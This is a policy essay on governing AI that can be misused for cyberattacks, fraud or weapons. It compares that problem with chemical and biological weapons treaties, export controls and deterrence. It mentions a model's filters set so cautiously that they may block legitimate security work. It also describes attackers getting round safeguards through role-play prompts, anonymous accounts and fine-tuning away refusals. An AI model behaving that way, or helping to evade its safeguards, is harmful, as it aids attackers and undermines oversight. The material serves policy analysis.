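# Governing AI That Can Be Used for Attacks: Norms, Deterrence and Export Control, and the Chemical and Biological Weapons Analogy

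## The question, its terms and the three ways of governing

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems can help users break into computers, commit fraud or develop weapons. Most also do ordinary useful work, which is usually what their makers built them for. Since the first international AI safety summit in 2023, governments and AI companies have argued over how to govern such systems. One recurring suggestion is to borrow from the rules states already apply to chemical and biological agents.

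HexStrike AI is a small example of the problem. It is a software framework that runs more than a dozen specialised AI agents, some of which look for bugs while others develop exploits, the code that uses a bug to break into a system. Security teams can use it to find weaknesses in their own systems by attacking them. According to SC Media's *HexStrike AI pentesting framework abused to exploit Citrix vulnerabilities*, criminals on underground forums were discussing how to use it against a popular Citrix network product about a week after three flaws in the product were disclosed. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) later described a suspected China-linked group using the framework against a Japanese technology firm. An attacker can run the program in the same way as a defender, but without the consent of the target's owner.

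Newer models have increased the danger. In April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) traces these abilities to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning, which makes them hard to remove without weakening that skill. The company held the model back from general release and gave it to large technology firms and other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could repair their own code first. Anyone who stole the model could have found much the same flaws before they were repaired.

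Criminals appear to have begun using other models to develop attacks. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported its first case of a zero-day exploit (one for a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believes criminals developed with AI. The exploit got past the second login step of a popular administration tool. Google's analysts inferred that a model had helped write the code because it had textbook formatting and an invented severity score. They do not think the model was one of Google's own, and they did not say which it was.

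Should governments treat AI that can be used for attacks as they treat nerve agents or dangerous pathogens? Would international norms, deterrence, or licensing modelled on export control suit it best? Both questions are hard to answer because anyone can download some capable models and keep them permanently, and because criminals ignore agreements.

### What the terms mean

A technology is dual-use if it has both legitimate uses and uses in weapons, attacks or crime. Export officials usually use the term more narrowly. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 countries, applies it to items with both civilian and military purposes. *Double-edged tech*, a brief from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, adopts that definition. The brief also cites a US policy on pathogen research that uses the term more broadly, to include dangers to public health,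 crops and the environment. The choice of definition matters for AI because the civil-military one would exclude a model whose only harmful use was criminal, such as helping a ransomware gang.

In its wide sense, though, the word also covers things like kitchen knives, so a second, narrower term is needed. Malicious-use-capable AI is an AI system that can substantially help someone attempting serious harm, whatever it was built for. The definition depends on what the system can do, so a model can meet it before anyone has misused it.

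The usual measure of "substantial" is uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a harmful task with a model than with other available help. An uplift study gives some participants a model and others, typically, only the internet. Testing the real task for biological and chemical weapons would risk breaking laws and treaties, so researchers often substitute a harmless one, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from more than 30 countries, found that early studies of this kind showed small effects or none, while a later one showed substantial help from models without safeguards.

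How much uplift a new model gives depends on the baseline. It may give a great deal over an internet search and almost none over the models already in circulation. A developer can fairly cite the second comparison when defending a release, but Bengio and colleagues warn that many small increases in risk, one from each release, can add up to a large one.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers and customers use it over the internet, so the provider can refuse or withdraw access and can fix a fault for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither. Sites that share the weights can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but a determined person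 will find or keep another copy.

Hosted and open-weight models are less separate than they look. Anyone who stole a hosted model's weights could remove its protections and run it unsupervised, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025. Open-weight models also catch up with closed ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) put the lag at "only several months". If that holds, restricting a hosted model only delays access to similar capabilities, and the benefit depends on how defenders use the time.

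Safeguards are the training, filters and account checks meant to stop a model from helping people cause harm. Training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Filters are separate programs that inspect requests and answers, and account checks establish who is asking. When someone downloads an open-weight model, only the training is sure to come with it, and the user can undo that by training the model further on harmful examples.

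All three can operate on a hosted model, but people still get around them. Google Threat Intelligence Group caught one group telling Gemini, Google's model, to act as a network security expert and look for flaws in routers, which a real expert might also ask it to do. Other groups obtained anonymous access through middlemen and opened accounts automatically.

Stricter filters catch more of this but also obstruct the people who defend networks. When Anthropic launched a later model, Fable 5, in June 2026, it set the protections so cautiously that they might block some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The company has since relied on vetting. From 6 October, security professionals could apply for one of three tiers of access with less restrictive filters. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model that "could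 be used both for good and for harm" and is available only to vetted organisations.

### Three kinds of dangerous system

Malicious-use-capable systems come about in different ways, and a remedy that works for one kind can be useless or costly for another.

Some AI tools are built for crime. Underground marketplaces sell them ready-made, along with AI-generated ransomware (programs that lock a victim's files until the victim pays), to buyers who could not have written them. These products have no honest customers whose interests a court or regulator must weigh, so the natural remedy is to pursue the sellers and buyers and shut down the infrastructure. Many such tools also rely on a model run by someone else, who can cut off access. PROMPTSPY, a piece of malicious software for Android phones, sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen and carries out the taps Gemini returns. Google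 disabled the accounts and other assets behind it. This would not have worked if the criminals had been running a downloaded model on their own machines.

Misuse of a general model is a different matter, because nearly everyone who uses the model is doing something harmless. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes hacking operations in which suspected state-sponsored groups, profit-seeking criminals and politically motivated individuals used Claude, its family of models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), the report's cases also involved fraud, surveillance, conventional weapons and biological research, and the company banned the accounts each time. An earlier Anthropic analysis drew on 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026.

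Those numbers include only what the company detected on its own computers. Nobody keeps a comparable count for downloaded models. Withdrawing a general model would also take it away from honest users, so the remedies target particular customers and requests. The developer of an open-weight model loses that option on the day of release, so its last real decision is whether to publish.

Specialised scientific models can also be turned to harm. Scientists train them on biological or chemical data and use them to predict how molecules behave or to design new ones. In one early demonstration, which Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers took a tool for making molecules less toxic and, with trivial changes, used it to make them more toxic. Most biological tools are open-weight, which leaves little room for account checks. But a design does no harm by itself. Someone has to obtain materials and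 equipment and carry out difficult laboratory work, which stolen passwords and working exploits don't require. Companies that make DNA to order can also screen what their customers request. A step like that is a chokepoint, where a government can enforce a rule, if few suppliers control it and every user must pass through it.

This classification is imperfect. HexStrike AI has legitimate users, as a general model does, but it is built solely to attack computers. General models can also now operate specialised scientific tools through a chat window, so a person with little training may be able to use the third kind of system through the second.

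### Norms, deterrence and export control

A norm is a shared expectation of proper conduct, which may or may not be legally binding. It influences what states and firms think is permissible. One example is the software industry's convention for disclosing flaws. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, then waits to publish it until 90 days have passed or about 45 days after a fix becomes available, whichever comes first. Companies follow the convention because they want to be seen as responsible and because they depend on others following it too.

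It also shows the limits of norms. A thief who finds the flaw feels no such obligation, and the timetable rests on the assumption that finding flaws is slow. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that some volunteer maintainers received so many findings that they asked the company to send them more slowly.

Deterrence leaves the attacker's views alone and works on the expected cost of an attack or its chance of success. Let *p* be the probability that the attacker is identified and punished, *L* the loss that the punishment inflicts, and *G* the attacker's expected gain. Deterrence by punishment, the threat of a cost afterwards, succeeds when

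*p* × *L* > *G*.

The gain has parts of its own. If *s* is the chance that the attack succeeds, *V* what success is worth to the attacker and *c* the cost of trying, then

*G* = *s* × *V* − *c*.

Deterrence by denial lowers *s*, which reduces the gain. If *s* × *V* falls below *c*, the attack is not worth attempting, even without a threat of punishment.

Suppose a criminal has a one-in-five chance of extorting $100,000 and must spend $5,000 to try. The expected gain is $15,000. If the chance of punishment is one in a hundred, the penalty must be equivalent to losing more than $1.5 million to deter the criminal. Better defences that halve the chance of success cut the expected gain to $5,000 and the necessary penalty to $500,000. If instead an AI model raises the original chance of success to three in ten and cuts the cost of trying to $1,000, the expected gain becomes $29,000 and the penalty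 must exceed $2.9 million.

The condition assumes that attackers weigh losses against gains, and it depends on *p* and *L* as the attacker sees them. *p* is the chance of being identified multiplied by the chance of being punished once identified. Police may know who a hacker is but be unable to arrest them if they live in a country that will not cooperate.

Project Glasswing is an attempt at denial, since an attack on a repaired flaw fails. In its early figures, repairs lag well behind discoveries. By 22 May 2026, about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own and other important software. In a separate scan of open-source projects, Anthropic had by its own estimate reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It was still early in the disclosure period, and more repairs were on the way. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reports that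 many partners also had the model write patches. But *s* falls only when users install the repair, and until then a published patch can show an attacker where to look.

Export control limits access by requiring a government licence to transfer listed goods, software or knowledge to foreign places or persons. It can stop an attacker who has no scruples and expects to gain but lacks the means. It works best on things that few suppliers make and nobody can easily copy. Advanced AI chips nearly fit this description, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. Models are harder to control because a file can cross a border in seconds. CFG points out that the Wassenaar Arrangement and the European Union's 2021 export regulation cover some weapons-related software but exclude software "generally available to the public", which on a plain reading includes open-weight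 models.

For hosted models, companies already run something like a licensing system. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, Axios reported, and by early June the company had expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments. OpenAI vets security researchers in a similar way. But a company can refuse access only to its own models, and unlike a government licensing office, it answers to its owners and customers.

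Chemical and biological weapons are the usual comparison because the materials and knowledge behind them also serve medicine and industry, and because treaties already ban the weapons but allow peaceful work. The two subjects also overlap. In 2025, several AI developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

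## How chemical and biological weapons are controlled, and how well it has worked

The main controls on chemical and biological weapons are two treaties, an informal group of exporting countries and a United Nations Security Council resolution. The most elaborate is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of chemical weapons in war, but it let states make and keep them, and many states reserved the right to retaliate with them. Trapp (2019) points out in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that these reservations largely reduced the protocol to a promise not to use the weapons first. Members of the convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they own.

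### A ban defined by purpose

A list of banned chemicals alone would not have been enough. Chlorine disinfects water and goes into plastics, so no government could give it up, yet the German army used it to kill people at Ypres in 1915. Chemists can also invent poisons that are not on any list.

The drafters' answer was the general purpose criterion. Under Article II, as reproduced in lagen.nu's *Convention prohibiting Chemical Weapons, 1993*, every toxic chemical and every precursor (a chemical used to make a toxic one) is a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. Police may therefore use tear gas on rioters, although the treaty bans its use as a method of warfare.

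Intentions are hard to prove, so the definition also requires the type and quantity of a chemical to fit its stated purpose. A defence laboratory can keep a few grams of the nerve agent sarin to test gas masks, but that purpose could not justify a warehouse full of it. In its explainer *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, calls this the principle of consistency.

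Chlorine is on none of the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists, but it still becomes a chemical weapon when someone releases it to hurt people, as The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains. The same reasoning covers poisons that nobody has made yet.

### Lists, declarations and inspections

The criterion determines what is illegal but not which of the world's many chemical plants inspectors should visit, so the treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 holds chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and ricin. Schedule 2 holds chemicals with modest commercial uses, and Schedule 3 holds chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene. According to *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), the drafters sorted chemicals by toxicity, history of use in war and commercial value.

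Updating the lists is slow. OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) records that members first amended them in 2019, when they added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1. The additions included Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists had developed decades earlier and attackers had used in England the year before. The general purpose criterion already made Novichok weapons illegal, but the routine duties to declare facilities and open them to inspectors depend largely on the schedules, so the delay mattered for detection.

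A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention has 30 days to declare its chemical weapons and any factory that has made them since 1946. It must close the factories within 90 days. The original members had ten years from the treaty's entry into force to destroy the weapons and factories while inspectors watched. Governments also report every year on civilian plants that handle scheduled chemicals above set amounts.

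The OPCW is about as independent as its member states were willing to make it. All of them sit in the Conference of the States Parties, which meets annually and makes the final decisions. An Executive Council of 41 members supervises day-to-day compliance. The Technical Secretariat employs the inspectors, who can send samples to a network of outside laboratories. A Scientific Advisory Board follows developments in chemistry and now also covers AI.

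Routine inspections do not require suspicion of wrongdoing. UK government guidance (2016) says they aim to check that a site's declaration is accurate and its activities are consistent with the treaty. Inspectors also visit plants that make organic chemicals not listed in the treaty's schedules, because many of these plants have equipment that could be used to make more dangerous ones.

A member that suspects another of a violation can request a challenge inspection at any site in that member's territory. *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* encourages states to talk first but does not require it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that inspectors can go in at 12 hours' notice and that the accused state cannot refuse. The Executive Council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters majority, or 31 of its 41 members.

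A former chief inspector at the OPCW called challenge inspections the convention's most significant feature (Gade, 2013), yet no state requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. The reasons are probably political. A state that accuses another may have to reveal its intelligence, and if the inspectors find nothing, it will have helped clear the state it suspects.

Inspectors establish the facts, and governments decide whether they amount to a violation and how to respond. Trapp notes that the negotiators never fully settled whether the Executive Council or each state should judge compliance, though the voting rules imply that the Council can. The Conference can suspend a violator's rights in the organisation and recommend collective measures such as sanctions. In grave cases it can bring the matter to the Security Council, which alone can authorise force.

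Treaties bind governments, not terrorists or crooked chemicals dealers, so Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to criminalize the forbidden activities for anyone on its territory and for its own citizens abroad. Enforcement depends on police and prosecutors as well as the inspectors in The Hague, and police and prosecutors matter more against small groups.

### One precursor, from the factory to the export licence

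Thiodiglycol is a solvent for inks and dyes. It is also a precursor of mustard gas, the blistering agent used in the First World War, and is listed in part B of Schedule 2. Suppose a factory makes 15 tonnes of it a year.

The owner first has to report the production to a national authority, which informs the OPCW. Under UK government guidance (2025), a declaration is mandatory above one tonne for a part B chemical and above one kilogram for the most sensitive chemicals in Schedule 2. NACWC's *Threshold List of Chemicals under Schedule-2* counts production in any of the past three years, as well as production planned for the next year.

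At 15 tonnes a year, the site is also open to inspection, because it exceeds the ten-tonne threshold that NACWC's *Thresholds* gives for part B chemicals. That threshold is ten times the level for declaring them. Inspectors compare the plant and its records with what the owner declared.

Suppose an ink manufacturer abroad orders four tonnes of the chemical. The sale is illegal if the manufacturer is in a country outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, which means Egypt, Israel, North Korea or South Sudan. If the manufacturer is in a member country, the convention allows the sale and the exporter's government decides whether to license it. The exporter applies for a licence and names the buyer, the use and the final destination. A licensing officer then has to judge whether the buyer really makes ink, and enough of it to need four tonnes.

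The exporting and importing countries later report their trade in the chemical to the OPCW. A mismatch between their reports can reveal that a shipment went missing, but many mismatches arise only because countries count their trade differently.

### The Australia Group and catch-all controls

Export licensing for such chemicals grew out of the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s. Iraq made mustard gas with ingredients bought abroad, including thiodiglycol. Two decades later, a Dutch court convicted one of the suppliers, Frans van Anraat, of complicity in war crimes. In 1984, after UN investigators had confirmed the use of chemical weapons against Iran, several governments began to restrict exports of precursors. But each had its own list, so a buyer refused in one country could try another.

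The Australia Group first met in 1985, after Australia proposed that exporting countries coordinate their controls. It now consists of 42 countries and the European Union. China and Russia are not members. The group has no treaty, inspectors or penalties. Its members agree on common lists of chemical precursors (such as thiodiglycol), pathogens, toxins and production equipment, and each requires a licence under its own law before anyone exports a listed item.

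Each government makes its own licensing decisions, but members follow a "no undercut" practice. When one refuses a licence, it tells the others, and they consult it before approving essentially the same sale. Otherwise the refusing country's exporter would lose the business to a foreign competitor, and the customer would still get the goods.

Even when countries share a control list, a buyer can order goods that fall just outside its specifications. Iraq's weapons programmes used plenty of ordinary industrial equipment, and in the late 1980s a West German company helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant that Libya passed off as a pharmaceutical factory. Governments responded with catch-all controls, which require a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, or the authorities warn, that it may end up in a weapons programme. The United States introduced these controls in the early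 1990s, and the European Union included them in its first regulation on dual-use exports in 1994. In 2002 the Australia Group made them a commitment for all its members.

A catch-all control applies the logic of the general purpose criterion to trade by restricting exports according to their use, whatever the item. It works only if someone knows or suspects that use. An exporter who asks no questions may never trigger it, and governments often depend on intelligence to do so.

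Many importing countries dislike this arrangement. Members of both weapons treaties promise not to hamper peaceful trade and research, and these countries see licence refusals by a self-selected group as a breach of that promise. The exporters answer that the treaties also forbid them to help anyone make weapons. The two sides have argued about this for about 40 years without agreeing.

### Resolution 1540

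Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, deals with people outside governments. It followed the exposure of a network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which had sold nuclear technology to several countries. The resolution forbids states from supporting any non-state group that seeks nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires them to outlaw such activity, secure dangerous materials, and police their borders and exports. The Council acted under its binding powers, so these duties apply to every UN member, including those that never joined the conventions.

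A committee collects national reports and offers help, but it cannot inspect a laboratory or punish a state that has done little. A country may have an excellent law but stop nothing at its ports because it has no trained licensing officers.

The OPCW works on the same problem with its members. Its paper *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* suggests reporting rules, codes of practice and export controls for chemicals that non-state groups might divert, including unscheduled ones like chlorine.

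### The Biological Weapons Convention and the missing inspectorate

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its ban also depends on purpose, so members may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. Kiribati became the 189th member in May 2025, according to CBW Events (2025), analyst Richard Guthrie's reporting service.

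The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and no counterpart to the OPCW. According to Wasil and colleagues, members are instead supposed to report by 15 April each year on matters such as their biodefence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks and vaccine factories. A support unit, which began in 2006 and has had three full-time staff, handles the reports, but nobody has the authority to check them. A state that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where five countries hold a veto.

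Compliance is harder to verify for biological weapons than for chemical weapons. Living agents multiply, so a violator does not need to keep a large stockpile that inspectors could find. Vaccine makers, breweries and weapons programmes can also use much the same equipment. Governments nevertheless spent a decade trying to agree on a way to verify compliance. A group of experts began to study possible measures in 1991, and from 1995 a separate negotiating group drafted a legally binding protocol with declarations and visits to laboratories.

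The United States rejected the draft in July 2001 and the negotiations stopped. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, objected that a cheat could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". The United States also feared that inspections would expose its companies' commercial secrets and its own biodefence work. These two objections conflict, because inspections thorough enough to find a hidden programme would reveal more of what honest laboratories want to keep private. Much of the chemical industry had accepted a similar trade-off when it backed the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the American drug and biotechnology industry was much less willing to do so.

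Formal talks on verification resumed only after members set up a working group in 2022 on seven topics, including compliance, scientific advice and help with peaceful uses of biology. The group was supposed to finish in December 2025, but CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reports that the session ended without a final report. Two more sessions followed in 2026. By late August, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally.

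That figure makes the talks look closer to success than they may be. The group works by consensus, and agreement on each paragraph is provisional until everyone accepts the whole. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions. The United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding" and about who may pay into a fund for poorer members. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identifies transfer controls as particularly contested. This disagreement continues the older dispute over export licences.

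Five working days remain, from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Even an agreement would not produce inspectors soon, because the plan is for a conference in 2027 to set up another working group to discuss verification. CBW Events (2026) found a clear consensus for this step in February.

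### What has worked and what has failed

The greatest success is the destruction of the declared chemical stockpiles. Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it Russian and American. Russia finished destroying its share in 2017 and the United States in July 2023. Both missed the original deadline of 2007 and an extended one of 2012, largely because burning or neutralising nerve agents safely was slow and expensive. OPCW inspectors verified the destruction. No other treaty has eliminated so much of a whole category of weapon under international supervision, but this record covers only the stockpiles that states declared.

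The Soviet biological programme was the worst known violation of either treaty. Wasil and colleagues date the founding of its main organisation, Biopreparat, to 1973, a year after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. It employed more than 50,000 people and stockpiled anthrax and smallpox, some of it prepared for intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official records.

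In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and no international body had the right to investigate. The scale of the biological weapons programme became clear only after two senior scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992. The Soviet government had accepted a clear ban on such weapons, but there was no means of checking compliance. It is uncertain how much inspectors would have found in so large and secretive a country.

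Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing about 20 people and injuring thousands. Domestic law and policing failed to prevent the attacks. Japan had no specific law against making sarin, and its police were slow to investigate a registered religious organisation despite complaints from neighbours and evidence from Matsumoto. Parliament passed a law against sarin within weeks of the subway attack. The Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force, but even if it had been, inspectors of declared industry would have had little reason to visit a sect's compound.

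In Syria, the inspectors did much of their job, but enforcement failed. A sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the convention that autumn and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy. But the declaration was incomplete, and government forces kept using sarin and chlorine. OPCW investigators attributed several attacks to them, including one on the town of Saraqib in February 2018. The Trench dates the report on the Saraqib attack to 12 April 2021. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights that month.

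Stronger measures required the approval of the Security Council, where Russia used its veto to protect its ally Syria. Trapp judges that the OPCW had managed compliance well until the Syrian war, and that the dispute over Syria then split its governing bodies, above all over whether investigators should name the guilty party. The government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's in December 2024 has let inspectors visit sites that his government never declared.

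The Novichok poisonings showed the limits of relying on states to declare their chemical weapons. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia's entire declared stockpile had been destroyed. Six months later, attackers smeared the nerve agent on the door handle of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury, England. Skripal and his daughter survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that summer after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison. Russia denies involvement.

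The OPCW's laboratories confirmed which agent the attackers had used. But Russia had declared no Novichok, the schedules did not yet list it, and an assassin needs so little that routine inspection of industry has almost no chance of finding it. Britain never asked for a challenge inspection. Individual governments imposed the punishments, and they are still doing so. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories. Britain linked them to Novichok and to a chemical that it believes killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024.

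### Why these weapons have stayed rare

Despite these failures, few states have used chemical weapons since the 1980s, and biological weapons have played almost no part in war. Guthrie's reports from Geneva give the biological convention "a major part" of the credit for preventing the spread of biological weapons that many had feared. This claim is hard to test because several other explanations predict the same result.

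Inspection can't be the main reason states refrain from using these weapons. The chemical treaty has inspectors and the biological treaty has none, yet a member state has repeatedly used chemical weapons. Inspection was still valuable in a narrower way, because it allowed Washington and Moscow to destroy their chemical stocks while each checked that the other was doing the same. The end of the Cold War also helped, as did the two governments' 1990 agreement to stop production and make deep cuts.

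Low military value explains more of the restraint, at least among the great powers. Gas drifts with the wind, and soldiers with masks and suits can survive it. Germs take days to work and may infect the attacker's own side. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before any treaty required it, and the United States had nuclear weapons for the purposes that germs might have served. But the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, and it kept its biological programme. The argument also fails when the targets have no protection. In Syria, chlorine helped to drive civilians and rebels out of besieged districts.

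Deterrence could explain several wartime decisions. Germany had nerve agents in the Second World War but never used them on the battlefield, partly because it feared retaliation. Iraq gassed Iranian troops, who at first could not reply in kind, but did not use its chemical weapons against the American-led coalition in 1991. The coalition also had good protective clothing, so deterrence by denial, the expectation that an attack would achieve little, may have mattered as much as the fear of punishment. Deterrence is weaker against a secret poisoning that a government can disclaim, because the chance of punishment, *p* in the earlier inequality, is low. That may be why Novichok has been used in assassinations but not in battles.

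These weapons are also subject to a taboo that is older than either convention. Governments accused of using them almost always deny it, as Syria and Russia have, which suggests that they expect the accusation to harm them. But the taboo did not protect Iranians from Iraq, which used gas against them for years while much of the world ignored it. The stigma recovered partly because governments later wrote it into a treaty. The taboo also does not deter a group that wants to kill as many people as possible.

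The main obstacle for such groups has been a shortage of materials and skills. Aum Shinrikyo had a lot of money, trained chemists and several years when the police largely left it alone. But the sarin it used in Tokyo was impure, and its members spread it by puncturing plastic bags with umbrellas. The sect had earlier tried to spread anthrax over the city, but it had grown a strain used in animal vaccines, and nobody is known to have fallen ill.

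## The argument that AI resembles a chemical or biological agent, and the objections

People who liken AI to a chemical or biological agent fear that a model could give the next Aum Shinrikyo the skill that the sect lacked. Their argument has four premises:

1. A few uses of AI could cause mass harm, such as helping someone start an epidemic, make a nerve agent or shut down a power grid.
2. Nobody can separate the useful form of the technology from the harmful one, because both draw on the same abilities.
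3. Weak actors gain the most. A state weapons programme already employs experts, while a small group may have none.
4. States, even hostile ones, share an interest in keeping these abilities from such actors. Resolution 1540 already assumes this for weapons of mass destruction.

The conclusion is that states should control access to capable AI roughly as they control access to dangerous chemicals and germs. A reader can accept all four premises and still doubt this. If the useful and harmful forms of AI are inseparable, every restriction also falls on honest users. And the premises show at most that keeping AI from weak actors would be desirable, not that governments can do it.

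### Where the argument came from

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) sets out most of this reasoning. Its 26 authors, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, called AI "dual-use in the same sense that human intelligence is". Software that looks for flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and a drone that delivers parcels may differ little from one that delivers explosives.

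They expect more attackers because AI makes attacks cheaper and easier to scale. In spear phishing, a fraudster writes to one victim while posing as a friend or colleague. This works better than mass spam but takes a lot of skilled research. A model that does the research cheaply opens spear phishing to people who could not have afforded it or who do not speak the victim's language. But established gangs can use the same model to reach many more victims, so it is not obvious that weaker attackers gain most.

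Brundage and colleagues suggested studying pre-publication risk assessment and "central access" services, which resemble today's hosted models. They doubted that limiting the spread of code would be enough, because some people would not comply and well-funded attackers could steal it. They also worried that policymakers without technical knowledge would write bad rules. They saw chemistry, biology, nuclear technology and cryptography as precedents worth examining, and cryptography as partly a warning. On cryptography, they cite a 1999 law article whose title describes the Wassenaar controls on encryption as "an ineffective export control regime".

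*Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) proposes borrowing a procedure from biology and treating research on large language models, the kind behind chatbots, as "dual use research of concern". The US National Research Council defined this category in its 2004 Fink Report. It covers research that could reasonably be expected to produce knowledge or technology that threatens public health, agriculture, the environment or national security.

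Influenza research shows why the category matters. In 2005 scientists published a reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic virus, adding late in the revision that the work would help protect public health. In 2012 other researchers reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between mammals. Critics thought the experiments created a greater danger than the one they were meant to study. A research moratorium followed, along with publishing restrictions that lasted a few months and a freeze on US federal funding that lasted until 2017.

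Grinbaum and Adomaitis adapted an American advisory board's list of seven kinds of worrying biological experiment to language models. In their version, making a germ more harmful becomes generating persuasive disinformation or strengthening cyberattacks. Defeating a vaccine becomes outpacing watermarks and fact-checking tools, and helping a germ to spread becomes disguising malicious code.

The list is much less useful when translated to AI, because it no longer picks out a few dangerous projects from many harmless ones. A biologist can test whether a particular strain defeats a particular vaccine, and most experiments in biology raise no such question. But nearly every new language model outpaces some watermark or fact-checking tool, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that powerful generative AI research as a whole should fall under the category.

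Governments would also have less leverage. The US government could halt the flu experiments it funded, but AI companies mostly fund their own research. Grinbaum and Adomaitis themselves see much of their proposal's value in raising political awareness. The timing of the review, before publication, does transfer well to open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights after release.

### The comparison, property by property

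Arms control is harder when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, and when the technology is deeply embedded in both the armed forces and the economy. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) takes this test from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe and finds that AI meets both conditions. Much of the chemical industry meets the first condition too, yet it is covered by a treaty with inspectors. A longer list of properties is therefore more informative than these two alone.

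*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026), a working paper, compares AI with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on eight dimensions and finds AI harder to control on most of them. The ratings are one author's judgement of AI near or above human level, so they may be too pessimistic for narrower systems. The table below uses some of the same dimensions and adds others that matter for misuse.

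| Property | Chemical and biological agents | Malicious-use-capable AI | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying cost | Each batch of a chemical needs new ingredients; germs multiply, but growing them takes skill | Copying weights costs almost nothing; running them takes computing power | Poor for chemicals, partial for germs |
| Physical scarcity | Some precursors and equipment have few suppliers | Advanced chips have few makers, but a finished model needs far less hardware than its training did | Partial |
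| Detectability | Chemical plants and stockpiles are visible; small biological programmes are easy to hide | Large data centres are visible; a downloaded copy is not | Poor for chemicals, closer for germs |
| Separability of civil use | Low for many precursors and much of biology; high for sarin | Low | Close, except for agents like sarin |
| Legitimate users | Specialists in industry, medicine and research | Potentially billions of people | Poor |
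| Defensive value | Defenders need small samples to test masks, detectors and vaccines | Network defenders need the full capability, at scale | Poor |
| Existing taboo | Strong, though governments have broken it | None against having the models; leadership in AI brings prestige | Poor |
| Military substitutes | Conventional weapons for most purposes, and nuclear weapons for some states | No close substitute for the most general systems | Poor |

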